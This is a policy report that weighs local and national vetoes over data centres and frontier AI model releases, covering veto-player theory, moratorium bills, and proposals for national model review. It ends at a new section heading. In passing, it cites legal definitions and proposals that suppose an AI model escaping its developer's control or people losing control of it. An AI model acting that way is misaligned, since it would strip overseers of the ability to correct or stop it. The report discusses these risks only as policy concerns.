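# Local vetoes over frontier AI deployment: whether they make it safer or merely slower

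## What a local veto is, and what it can stop in AI

A local veto is the power of a town, county, state or single country to stop a project whose effects reach well beyond its borders. Landfills, airports, prisons and power lines have faced such vetoes for decades, and in the 2020s so did data centres, which house the servers that run AI models. Local opposition blocked or delayed data centre projects worth an estimated $156 billion in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, and more places introduced restrictions in 2026. Some governments can also keep an AI service out of their territory, and a very few can interrupt the release of a model.

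Supporters see these powers as a check on an industry that national governments have been slow to regulate, while critics say they delay useful buildings without reducing the dangers of AI.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of developers make. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was one at its general release in June 2026. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the term "a moving relative benchmark" because its meaning shifts as models improve. California's 2025 law SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead sets a fixed threshold. It applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a state department must reconsider that number every year.

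Deployment is putting a model into use. It requires the developer to release the model and data centres to run it. When a customer types a question to Fable 5, the question goes to a server in a data centre, which sends back the answer. A county official may therefore vote on whether to allow some of the machines that run the model without ever having heard of it.

A veto point is a body or stage in a decision whose refusal is enough to stop or suspend a project. In the spring of 2026, the County Commission of Box Elder, Utah, was a veto point for a 40,000-acre data centre, more than twice the size of Manhattan. The commission could have refused the project but approved it unanimously, over local protests. The conflict was a siting dispute, a disagreement over whether a facility with wide benefits and local burdens may go in a particular place.

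Public bodies and developers have several tools besides simply approving or rejecting a project. Environmental review is a legal duty to study and publish a project's likely effects before a public body approves it. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, for example, a federal agency must publish such a study before it permits a large pipeline on public land, but it may then permit the pipeline whatever the study found. A moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications, such as the one Governor Kathy Hochul of New York placed on new data centres by executive order. In a community benefit agreement, a developer promises local benefits by contract, usually in return for support or an end to opposition. For instance, a data centre company might pay for a new well in return for a residents' association dropping its lawsuit.

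Three more terms describe how interested parties distort or avoid a review. Capture happens when a narrow interest, whether the developer, a rival or an unrepresentative local group, uses a review for its own ends. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, raised that worry about the White House's unpublished rules for testing frontier models, which the big companies had read and most open-source developers had not. Forum shopping is choosing the place, agency or court most likely to give the wanted answer. For example, a developer might compare planning boards and tax offers in several of the thirty-eight states that offer data centres some kind of tax incentive before filing anywhere. Preemption happens when a higher level of government removes a lower level's power to decide, as West Virginia's legislature did when it barred counties and towns from limiting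 the creation of data centres "in any way".

### Why more vetoes make change harder

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Greece's parliament can change a law by itself, while in the United States the House, the Senate and the president must agree, unless two-thirds of both chambers override the president. Tsebelis's main result is that change gets harder as the number of veto players rises, as their preferences move further apart, and as each one becomes more united internally. Unity matters because a divided council can form different majorities for different proposals, so it can accept more of them.

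Suppose, with invented numbers, that several bodies must decide how many megawatts of data centre to allow in a valley that has none, and that each prefers the outcome closer to its ideal. A county board whose ideal is 100 megawatts will accept anything under 200, because 200 is as far from its ideal as zero is. A state energy commission whose ideal is 300 will accept anything under 600. If both must agree, the possible outcomes run from zero to 200. If a town council whose ideal is 20 also has a veto, the upper limit falls to 40. If a water board that wants no data centre has one too, nothing passes. Tsebelis calls the range of outcomes that every veto holder would accept the winset of the status quo.

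An extra veto player does not always matter, though. A planning board with an ideal of 200, added to the county and the commission, would accept anything under 400, so it would rule out nothing the county has not already ruled out. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls such a player "absorbed". Counting permits is therefore a poor way to measure how hard it is to build something. Ten agencies that want roughly the same thing amount to one or two vetoes, and a single agency with an unusual view can be decisive.

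Tsebelis cites the European Union as a practical example. Until 1987 its member governments decided by unanimity, so each held a veto. The Single European Act let them decide many questions by qualified majority, hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The case fits the theory, but the governments that signed the act presumably wanted the single market too, so the change in voting rule cannot be the whole explanation.

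Tsebelis does not call stability good or bad in itself, since whoever likes the status quo will like the obstacles to changing it. In AI, deadlock among reviewers preserves the status quo whether that means a data centre stays unbuilt or a model already on sale stays on the market. A rule that many bodies must agree before anything happens will therefore hold back the recall of a dangerous model as much as it holds back new construction.

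The theory also assumes that a single political system makes a single decision. A developer that one county rejects can try the next, so vetoes that make a particular site very hard to use may have little effect on the number of data centres in the country.

### Three things a veto can reach

A local refusal can apply to a data centre, an AI service in one place, or the release of a model. Local powers also vary in strength. A true veto stops a project unless a higher authority overturns it, a delay suspends the project for a time, and a demand for information requires the developer to disclose something but lets the project go ahead.

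| What is at stake | Who can act | What the power amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre | County or town that controls land use | True veto over that site, unless state law removes it |
| A data centre | Governor or state legislature, by moratorium | Delay |
| A data centre | State energy commission, where it controls connection to the grid | True veto over a connection |
| A data centre | Residents who sue over faulty permits | Usually delay |
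| A robotaxi service | State licensing agencies, as in California | True veto within the state |
| A police camera system | City council | True veto over that city's police |
| A model's release | US cities and counties | No power |
| A model's release | California, under SB 53 | Demand for information |
| A model's release | US federal government | Voluntary preview on paper; a suspension in practice in June 2026 |
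| A model's release | European Commission | Power to seek restriction, withdrawal or recall, with fines behind it |

Data centres have the most veto points by far, and different levels of government contest them. Some states have told municipalities to process permits faster and have narrowed the grounds for refusing them. In others, the state itself is the obstacle. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, saying she would have signed the bill had it exempted one data centre that already had approval. A veto can therefore also block restrictions on data centres, because a moratorium is a change from the status quo.

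Services are simpler to tie to a place, because a car drives on particular streets and a camera hangs on a particular pole. But in California, two state agencies license robotaxis, and a city that objects can only argue its case before them. Cities have more control over police technology. In 2019, San Francisco's supervisors barred city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition, without needing anyone's permission.

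Local authorities have almost no power over model releases. Under California's SB 53, a developer must publish its safety framework and report serious incidents, but no official in California may block a model, and the penalty for a violation is capped at $1 million. At federal level, the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other partners, and expressly created no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. Anthropic could not screen out foreign nationals at short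 notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. The department lifted the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

So one government's order about foreigners became a worldwide veto for 18 days. The reach of a release veto can depend far more on where the developer is based than on where the users are.

The European arrangement works after the fact. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Its officials treat these powers as a fallback, and *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with the developer as "a first tool of choice".

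### Local risk and wide risk

Local risk is harm that falls near a facility or service. For a data centre, it means noise, light, dirty air, the use of thousands of gallons of cooling water a day at most sites, and electricity demand that can raise the neighbours' bills. For a robotaxi, it means crashes. Wide risk is harm that does not depend on where a model runs. For example, a model that can help somebody make a pathogen can do so from servers in Utah or Norway. SB 53 has a usable legal definition of the worst wide risk, which it calls "catastrophic risk" and defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident has to involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime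 that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

A body that judges one kind of risk may know nothing about the other, mostly because of the information it receives. County commissioners get a site plan, a noise study and an estimate of water use. Those documents need not identify the models that the building will run, and the tenant can change the models the day after it opens. The commissioners also couldn't easily find out how dangerous a given model is, because the June executive order makes the government's tests of models' hacking ability classified. Under the same order, the head of the National Security Agency decides which models count as worrying, but has no reason to know how much groundwater Box Elder County has.

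California wrote this division of labour into law with SB 53, which preempts any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 specifically on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A Californian town may still object to a data centre's generators, but it may not set its own safety standard for the models that run there.

In practice people mix the two kinds of risk, often in the developer's favour. Box Elder's officials gave national security as one of their reasons for approving the project. West Virginia's legislators cited competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks when they took the decision away from their counties. On the other side, the Center for American Progress observes that public distrust of AI is increasingly expressed as anger at data centres. This is understandable, since someone who fears mass unemployment or an uncontrollable system can attend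 a hearing on a data centre but not on the release of a model. The fear may be well founded, but the county's file will hold very little evidence with which to test it.

The line between local and wider effects is also less clear than the definitions suggest. A large data centre's demand for power can raise bills across a utility's whole territory, far outside the county that voted on the project.

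### What "safer" has to mean

To answer whether local vetoes make frontier AI safer or merely slower, we need to specify who is supposed to be safer, what risk they face, and what review would have happened without the veto.

If Box Elder's commissioners had refused the project, residents near the site would have avoided its noise and demand for water. If the developer had then built across the state line, residents there would have faced both. This is displacement, the movement of a refused project and its risks to another place. Neither decision would have made people in a third state safer from AI-assisted cyberattacks, unless enough refusals left developers short of computing for long enough to slow model development.

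It matters which risk is meant, because a refusal can lower one danger and leave or raise another. A city without robotaxis has no robotaxi crashes but still has the crashes its human drivers cause. The effect of a delay also depends on how the time is used. A moratorium may leave people better off if the state uses it to measure its aquifers and rewrite its electricity tariffs, but if applications only pile up, it just postpones the same decision.

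Critics of local vetoes tend to compare them with a competent national regulator, which the United States did not have in 2026. Federal officials finished a voluntary testing framework in August, but it was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). They also had an export-control power, which they had used once, abruptly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to that use, but also said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power of this kind, with judicial review. A county's refusal should therefore be compared with no review at all, the improvised federal review of 2026, and a statutory review that so far exists only as a proposal.

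## The case for many local vetoes

Defenders of local vetoes point to a gap in federal oversight. If nobody in Washington reliably reviews frontier AI, they would rather have many imperfect checks than none. Their arguments rest on redundancy, consent, leverage and time, and each one works only if some premise holds in practice.

### Redundancy

The oldest argument comes from public administration. In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau argued against the idea that an efficient government gives each task to only one agency. He opened with a flight that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. Engineers build in that spare capacity on purpose, and Landau thought governments should too.

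The underlying mathematics comes from John von Neumann, who showed in the 1950s that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts. In the simplest case, given in Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009), two components each have a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.00000001. Each extra component multiplies the protection, so Landau expected the cost to be "quite manageable", in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022).

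A state water agency may notice that a data centre threatens an aquifer when a county board has missed it. Legal scholars defend overlapping government on similar grounds. Verchick and Mendelson, in *Preemption and Theories of Federalism*, call American government "an experiment in redundancy". On Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Camacho and Glicksman describe overlapping authority as an additional safety net against too little regulation. Engel, in *Harnessing the Benefits of Dynamic Federalism in Environmental Law*, includes a check on regulatory capture among the benefits, since a developer that has won over one body still has to face another.

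Landau's second reason was that a single plan gives its managers nothing to compare it with, so they can't tell whether it was a mistake. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau recommending that several competing strategies be run separately, each treated as an experiment. Local control of data centres produces such experiments without anyone planning them. Groton, Connecticut, banned the larger ones, while Box Elder accepted one of the largest ever proposed. In ten years somebody could compare the two places' water tables and tax receipts, if someone has kept the records.

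The arithmetic fails if the reviewers aren't independent. In 1996 the guidance computer on Europe's Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too big to handle. Its identical backup shut down for the same reason, and the rocket broke apart. Downer also describes a Boeing 747 that lost all four engines in 1982 when it flew through volcanic ash. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Farnam Street quotes, warned that independence in design is "not necessarily independence in fact".

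Local reviewers can fail together in two ways. If the county, the water board and the state agency all rely on a hydrology report that the developer paid for, an error in the report gets past all of them. The hope of tax revenue can also push every poor county in a region toward approval at once.

Even independent reviewers will all miss a risk that none of them checks for, such as a model's ability to help someone attack a power grid.

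### Consent and local knowledge

The writer and organiser Astra Taylor makes the argument from consent in a May 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance & Fighting "Billionaire Big Tech Agenda"*. Factories used to bring jobs along with their pollution, but a huge data centre, Taylor said, brings perhaps 30, 50 or 100 jobs, often low-paid work in security or cleaning, while the neighbours get the noise and the exhaust from gas turbines. Taylor told The New Republic that people are angry partly because companies build without residents' knowledge and consent. In a Gallup poll published on the day of the Democracy Now! interview, seven out of ten Americans opposed having a data centre near them.

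The moral argument for local vetoes is that people who bear a burden should be able to refuse it. The practical argument is that residents know things a distant regulator doesn't, such as which wells already run low in August, or that a company has been running its "temporary" turbines for a year. A veto also gives developers a reason to listen, because they must offer residents something they would accept.

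But the people who hold the veto may not be the people who are harmed, as Box Elder's protesters found. People can also dispute who counts as local. Kevin O'Leary, a leading investor in the Box Elder project, estimated that over 90% of the protesters came from outside the county or the state, a claim Taylor called absurd. Monterey Park, California, avoided that argument by letting its voters decide, and they passed a permanent ban.

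The case for local vetoes depends most on refusals holding. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that supports local resistance, concedes in its guidance *Moratoriums* that they may not. After opposition in Memphis, a developer moved a data centre project across the state line into Mississippi, where it affected people who "breathe the same air and drink the same water". The Memphis objectors had succeeded, but the move left them with no say over the project.

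Holly Buck, who teaches environment and sustainability at the University at Buffalo, extends the point globally. In an article that Democracy Now! quoted, Buck called a moratorium "a terrible idea" because industries send their burdens to places with weaker governance and cheaper labour. Buck would rather regulate AI as a public utility. Taylor replied in the interview that democratic control first needs leverage. That may well be true, but it doesn't address Buck's worry about where the data centres would go.

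### Leverage

Taylor and Saul Levin answered Buck in a Guardian article that centred on leverage. "You need to have leverage to have any kind of democratic control," Taylor said in the interview. AI companies have money and access to the president that ordinary citizens lack, but they need land, power and permits in particular places, where a few hundred residents can get in the way. Taylor calls data centres "local chokepoints". On this view, enough obstruction would make the companies and Congress accept national rules they would otherwise refuse, and those concessions matter more than stopping any one building.

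Engel's work on environmental law lends some support to the case for local vetoes. Engel argues that overlapping authority may be essential to start regulation at the level of government best placed to regulate, so a state or town can be useful even when it should not write the final rule.

The most developed attempt to turn leverage into law is the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced on 25 March. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version in June. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres nationwide, including projects already under way. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as any site above 20 megawatts that either uses liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of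 servers.

The halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws expressly ending it. Those laws would have to require federal review and approval of AI products before release and ensure that the gains from AI reach workers. They would have to prevent new data centres from raising consumers' bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, and require them to create union jobs. They would also have to give affected communities the power "to approve or reject" each data centre, although the bill doesn't define an affected community or specify how it would decide.

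The bill thus links local and wider risks by using a halt on construction to obtain a licensing system for models. If Congress deadlocked, construction would stay halted rather than continue as it does today, so companies would need Congress to act. A later Congress could still repeal the halt.

The bill's sponsors also anticipated displacement abroad, so it would ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. This answers Buck more directly than Taylor does, but it would require most of the world to copy a demanding American statute or go without American hardware, and countries could still buy from suppliers beyond the reach of US law.

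So far this leverage has not produced a law. LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) showed the Senate bill still in committee at the end of August, with Sanders as its only sponsor. The House version began with nine cosponsors. Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms, and on 17 November several House members and members-elect, including Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new data centers* (2026). The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centres, could then veto it.

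Leverage might also produce the wrong law. A company tired of fighting county by county can either accept national safety rules or persuade a legislature to take away the counties' powers, as West Virginia's did. The AI Now Institute clearly sees this danger, since it advises that any federal moratorium include a clause keeping stricter state and local rules in force.

If national rules do come, Congress may cap power bills to calm voters without requiring tests of AI models. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office, lists "the future of humanity" among the things that harmful AI products threaten. The corresponding passage of *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from her office, lists "long-term economic and social stability" instead. At the November event, Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke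 about energy prices, the grid, air and water. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) applaud the local campaigns but worry that the attention to data centres obscures the companies' concentration of political and financial power.

### Time

"A moratorium will give us time," Sanders said at the launch, according to Engadget's *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduce a bill to pause US data center construction* (2026). The argument is that AI improves faster than governments can write rules for it, so slowing AI gives governments a chance to catch up. On this view, delay protects people even if no reviewer finds a fault in a particular project.

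Suppose a model able to help an amateur make a pathogen is 12 months away, and a law requiring companies to test for that ability is 18 months away (both dates are invented). If a pause delays the model by six months, the law will be in place when it arrives. But if legislators start work only once the danger is visible, the pause delays the law too, and the model still arrives first. So the argument that a pause gives lawmakers time holds only if the pause slows the models and lawmakers work during it. The evidence on whether local resistance slows models comes later in this report.

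Local governments have at least used moratoriums to draft rules. The AI Now Institute advises a minimum of 180 days, so that a town has time to notify and involve residents, and says the usual purpose is to update the municipal code or zoning. Groton paused data centres above 5,000 square feet for a year, and later banned those above 12,500. Governor Hochul's one-year pause in New York is also meant to leave time for regulations, according to Sonali Kolhatkar's column for OtherWords, which supports a national moratorium.

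A year is enough time for a town to write a zoning code. It is much less clear that a town's pause gives lawmakers time to pass a law on frontier models, which the town can't write. A county moratorium expires on a fixed date whether or not Congress has acted, and only the federal bill would make the end of the pause depend on the safeguards.

The bill also cites AI executives who have said they would welcome a slowdown. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he would back a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar offer, but no county can meet that condition.

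### Why advice is not enough

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that ethics review changes very little without the power to refuse, which is a reason to give local bodies a veto rather than only the power to hold hearings and publish advice. The paper is about the military use of AI research, and it gives three reasons why good intentions fail there. Responsibility is spread over so many people that each can blame the others. Institutions that hold back lose money to competitors that don't. And the paperwork of an ethics review takes the place of a decision, so an organisation can document its concerns and carry on.

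One proposal is a narrow veto over the transfer and use of research, leaving inquiry and publication free. It could be used only for reasons set out in advance, such as credible military integration, surveillance aimed at marginalised groups or violations of international law. A committee would decide, researchers who objected would be protected from retaliation, and anyone refused could appeal. In one sample rule for grant-holders, the committee would include at least two academics, an ethicist or policy expert, and two representatives of communities that the research might affect, and its decisions would be public. Most county boards have no rules this precise on when they may refuse a data centre.

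Sahoo and colleagues' best precedent is the institutional review board, the committee that must approve research on human subjects in institutions with US federal funding. These boards followed the 1972 exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Researchers can't start without a board's approval, and abuses on that scale are now rare, although changes in medical ethics and the law also contributed. Sahoo and colleagues also acknowledge that a board has authority only over risks to participants, not over harm to anyone else.

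Their mathematical model adds no evidence. It measures harm on a scale that starts at 100 and falls as the product of three quantities rises: the amount of ethics review, the enforceable share of responsibility, and institutional restraint. Without a veto, the default settings for a chain of six organisations give an enforceable share of about 0.13 and restraint of 0.15, so even complete ethics review lowers harm only to about 98. With a veto, the model sets the enforceable share to 1 and lets the user choose the level of restraint. With complete ethics review, harm then falls to 10 if the user chooses 0.9 and to 80 if the user chooses 0.2.

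The model's conclusion that a veto works is therefore built into its assumptions. Its harm formula also has no term for useful projects that a committee wrongly refuses, so within the model a stricter veto can only do good.

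## The case against them, and for one national review

Critics of local vetoes disagree about most other things. Some want a government that can get things done, and some want more data centres sooner. Others fear advanced AI enough to welcome a slowdown, but doubt that a county board can bring one about. Many critics would prefer review by one competent national body.

### Vetocracy and the cost of procedure

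The political scientist Francis Fukuyama popularised the word "vetocracy" for a system in which it is easier to stop a government from acting than to get anything done. The idea draws on Tsebelis's work on veto players, but Tsebelis treats the resulting stability as neither good nor bad, while Fukuyama calls the American version decay. His example in *America in Decay* (2014) is the port of Oakland, California, which planned in the 1970s to dredge its harbour for larger container ships. Several federal agencies and their Californian counterparts had to approve the work. Opponents went to court over one proposal after another for disposing of the toxic mud, and the port had no final plan until 1994, by which time the cost was many times the original estimate. The objectors may have been right about the mud, but nobody had the authority to weigh their concerns against the port's needs and decide.

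Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, disputes the beliefs that keep such rules in place. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), he argues that American lawyers expect hearings, comment periods and lawsuits to make government legitimate and protect it from capture, but that these procedures often do neither. People also judge a government by its competence and speed, so an agency that takes ten years to make a decision loses their respect however many hearings it holds. Groups with time and lawyers can also make better use of each extra step than groups without them.

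Evidence from local planning meetings partly supports this. Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick compared the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in Massachusetts with voter records. The people who spoke were older than their neighbours, more likely to own their homes, and mostly opposed to new housing. Someone who works nights and would like a construction job probably doesn't speak at these meetings.

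But the critique fits some local vetoes better than others. Bagley was writing about rules that tie up government agencies, not private companies. Groton's ban gave every developer a clear answer. A years-long lawsuit over a permit the county has already granted is much more like the Oakland harbour case. And a company that can pay for a billion-dollar campus can usually hire better lawyers than the people next door, so the objectors may give up first when procedures are long.

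### Lost investment and competition with China

Think tanks that favour faster building, including the R Street Institute, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and the Manhattan Institute, argue that local vetoes reduce investment and that the delays help China. A new data centre brings construction work and property tax to its county and computing power to the country's AI industry, and each year spent waiting for permits postpones these benefits. Meanwhile, Chinese developers keep building, and residents there have far less power to block a project that the central government wants. On this view, a county that refuses a data centre harms people who have no vote there.

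That cost is hard to measure. The estimate of $156 billion in blocked or delayed projects for 2025 overstates the loss, because delayed projects may still be built and blocked ones may move to another county. When a project moves, the first county loses the tax revenue but the country keeps the computing power.

A state ban may have only a tiny effect on the race with China. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has estimated that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by five to ten hours. Amodei reckons that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's latest essay. If both figures are roughly right, a state ban does almost nothing to make AI safer or to help China.

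The competition argument is stronger against a nationwide halt such as the one in Sanders's bill. But it also counts against any safety rule that causes delay, including a national review of models. Anyone who relies on it needs to say how much delay they would accept to keep a dangerous model off the market.

### The objection from people who fear advanced AI

Some people oppose data centre moratoriums even though they believe advanced AI could help terrorists make weapons or could escape human control. Most would like AI development to slow down. They doubt blocking data centres will slow it, and they worry that the campaign for moratoriums will make better rules harder to pass.

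Part of the critics' case is that local vetoes mostly affect the use of AI models, not their training. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months and enormous quantities of data, and it happens at perhaps a dozen large campuses. Most of these are far from large groups of angry neighbours, although xAI's Colossus in Memphis is an exception, and local opponents do not appear to have blocked any of them. The data centres they do block would mostly have run finished models for customers. Blocking these makes AI slower and more expensive for the public and gives voters less experience of what the models can do, but it does not delay the training of the next model.

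However, the line between training and use is becoming less clear because developers now use their existing models to help build new ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This use of AI also requires servers, so a severe shortage of computing power could slow development. In a mild shortage, a developer would presumably put its own research first and raise prices for customers, as the critics expect.

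Refused projects also move. Training mainly needs electricity and empty land, and a county that turns a data centre away usually has rivals that want it, so companies often leave without contesting the decision. If enough projects went abroad, American regulators would lose their authority over them. Frontier training now takes place at a few enormous sites whose heat makes them hard to hide. Developers might divide a campus into smaller buildings to attract less attention, which would make inspection harder.

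Even a national halt might achieve less than its supporters expect. Existing data centres would keep running, and developers would spend their money on better research using the chips they had and on power supplies for when construction resumed. A one-year halt might then delay the most capable models by only a few months. When it ended, developers could combine improved methods with a large amount of new computing power, and models' abilities could jump faster than safety researchers could respond. People in the field call this stored-up potential an "overhang". Sanders's bill partly addresses this by tying the end of its halt to new safeguards.

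The first political objection is that some of the environmental claims are false, such as the belief that every question to a chatbot uses a bottle of water. Early estimates put the energy used by a question at about that of ten Google searches, a tiny part of anyone's daily consumption. If campaigners for AI safety repeat such claims to win allies, listeners who discover the error have a reason to doubt their warnings about pathogens as well. The claims may also lead people away from those warnings, because someone who thinks AI is a wasteful toy will find it hard to believe that it is dangerous.

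When a Heatmap poll asked opponents of data centres to explain their opposition in their own words, very few mentioned anything like these wider risks. That fits poorly with the Center for American Progress's view that anger at data centres expresses a general distrust of AI, although distrust of the companies may make people more willing to believe the worst about water use. Some local objections have a stronger basis, since exhaust from gas turbines harms the people who breathe it whether or not the claims about water are true.

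A moratorium may also let politicians look tough without regulating models. If one candidate promises to ban data centres and another promises strict testing of frontier models, voters may think the first is harder on the AI companies, although testing would constrain them more. Once a legislature has passed a moratorium, its members can say they have dealt with AI, and a second bill about models may seem unnecessary. There is slight evidence against this worry. Governors who campaigned on tougher data centre rules won in several states in November 2026, and Senate Democrats are preparing broad AI legislation anyway, according to Parekh, but drafting a bill is much easier than passing one.

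These critics object mainly to halts by a single town, state or country. Some of them would consider a national moratorium if strong export controls kept China from catching up. A delay of six to twelve months might also leave some of the hardest decisions to the president elected in 2028, which would be an improvement if that president were more competent on AI.

### A national review with power to block

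The alternative is a reviewer that examines the models themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would create one and would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei wants to slow AI development but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Developers would have to assess a model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, since it could be stolen before its release. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check whether it could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and whether people might lose control of it. The government could then block its release or stop a training run. Like bank examiners, outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with much the same access as employees. An agency would also set capability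 thresholds, and a developer whose model reached one without matching safety and security could not continue. Parekh notes that these thresholds and the power to stop training together come close to requiring a licence to train.

Amodei's remaining proposal deals with recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then build still better ones faster. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, which would give people time to study the new model first. If a company produced such a model every four months (an invented figure), a 60-day wait would take up half the time before the next one arrived, and a 90-day wait would take up three-quarters.

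A national reviewer would have two advantages over a county. It would see test results and training records rather than a site plan and a noise study, so it could judge the wider risks. It could also block a model wherever in the country its servers were, so a developer could not avoid a refusal by moving to another county.

Amodei wants other checks alongside national review. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval passages in which Amodei writes that federal law should mainly set minimum standards, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A town could still refuse a data centre because of its noise. The plan would therefore add a national veto on models but keep local vetoes on buildings, so it would not help a developer who cannot get a permit.

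There is also a left-wing case for going beyond local vetoes. Buck's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, the article in the socialist magazine Jacobin that drew Taylor and Levin's reply, calls the moratorium a "massive strategic blunder for the Left" because a measure meant to stop wealth from concentrating would probably concentrate it further. Buck wants the public to govern how AI develops, while Amodei wants experts to certify that models are safe. But a public utility model need not be national. State commissions regulate most of what American households pay for electricity, so Buck's plan might create fifty reviewers.

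Congress has not passed anything like Amodei's law, and President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, would have to sign it (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### The charge of regulatory capture

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," Sacks wrote, while businesses that build small custom models could not. Suppose that compliance costs $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it. A rule that looks strict can therefore protect the large companies that asked for it from smaller competitors.

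Amodei answers that the law would not cover the start-up, since it applies only at or near the frontier. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that users can download and strip of their safeguards. If Congress exempts small models, it does nothing about that danger, and if it covers them, Sacks's objection about cost applies again.

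In September, Sacks had also asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, Bolt reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Anthropic's own conduct suggests one answer, which is that a company that waits alone gives its rivals a lead, while a legal requirement would hold them all back equally. Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, but it will wait only 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next, far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everybody. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

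Capture worries people on the other side as well. Dave Karpf, who studies the manifestos of technology executives, responded to Amodei's first essay on the subject by asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argued that bank examiners work only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that Amodei had adopted the idea of examiners without the penalties. The November plan fixes much of this problem by giving the government power to block models.

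The best evidence for the capture charge is a confidential draft bill that Anthropic showed to congressional offices and Politico published in October. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in California's SB 53, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could have paid their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results, and the bill would have preempted some state rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the bill arguably made dangerous models harder to stop than they already were.

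Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the draft. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, replied that the text did not contain everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) found his statement inadequate in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. In an essay six weeks later, Amodei asked for much more, including the power to stop training. Still, the draft supports its critics' fear that its rules were too weak to have much effect on the largest companies. Sacks made a different charge, as he fears rules so expensive that only those companies can follow them.

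### One reviewer can fail

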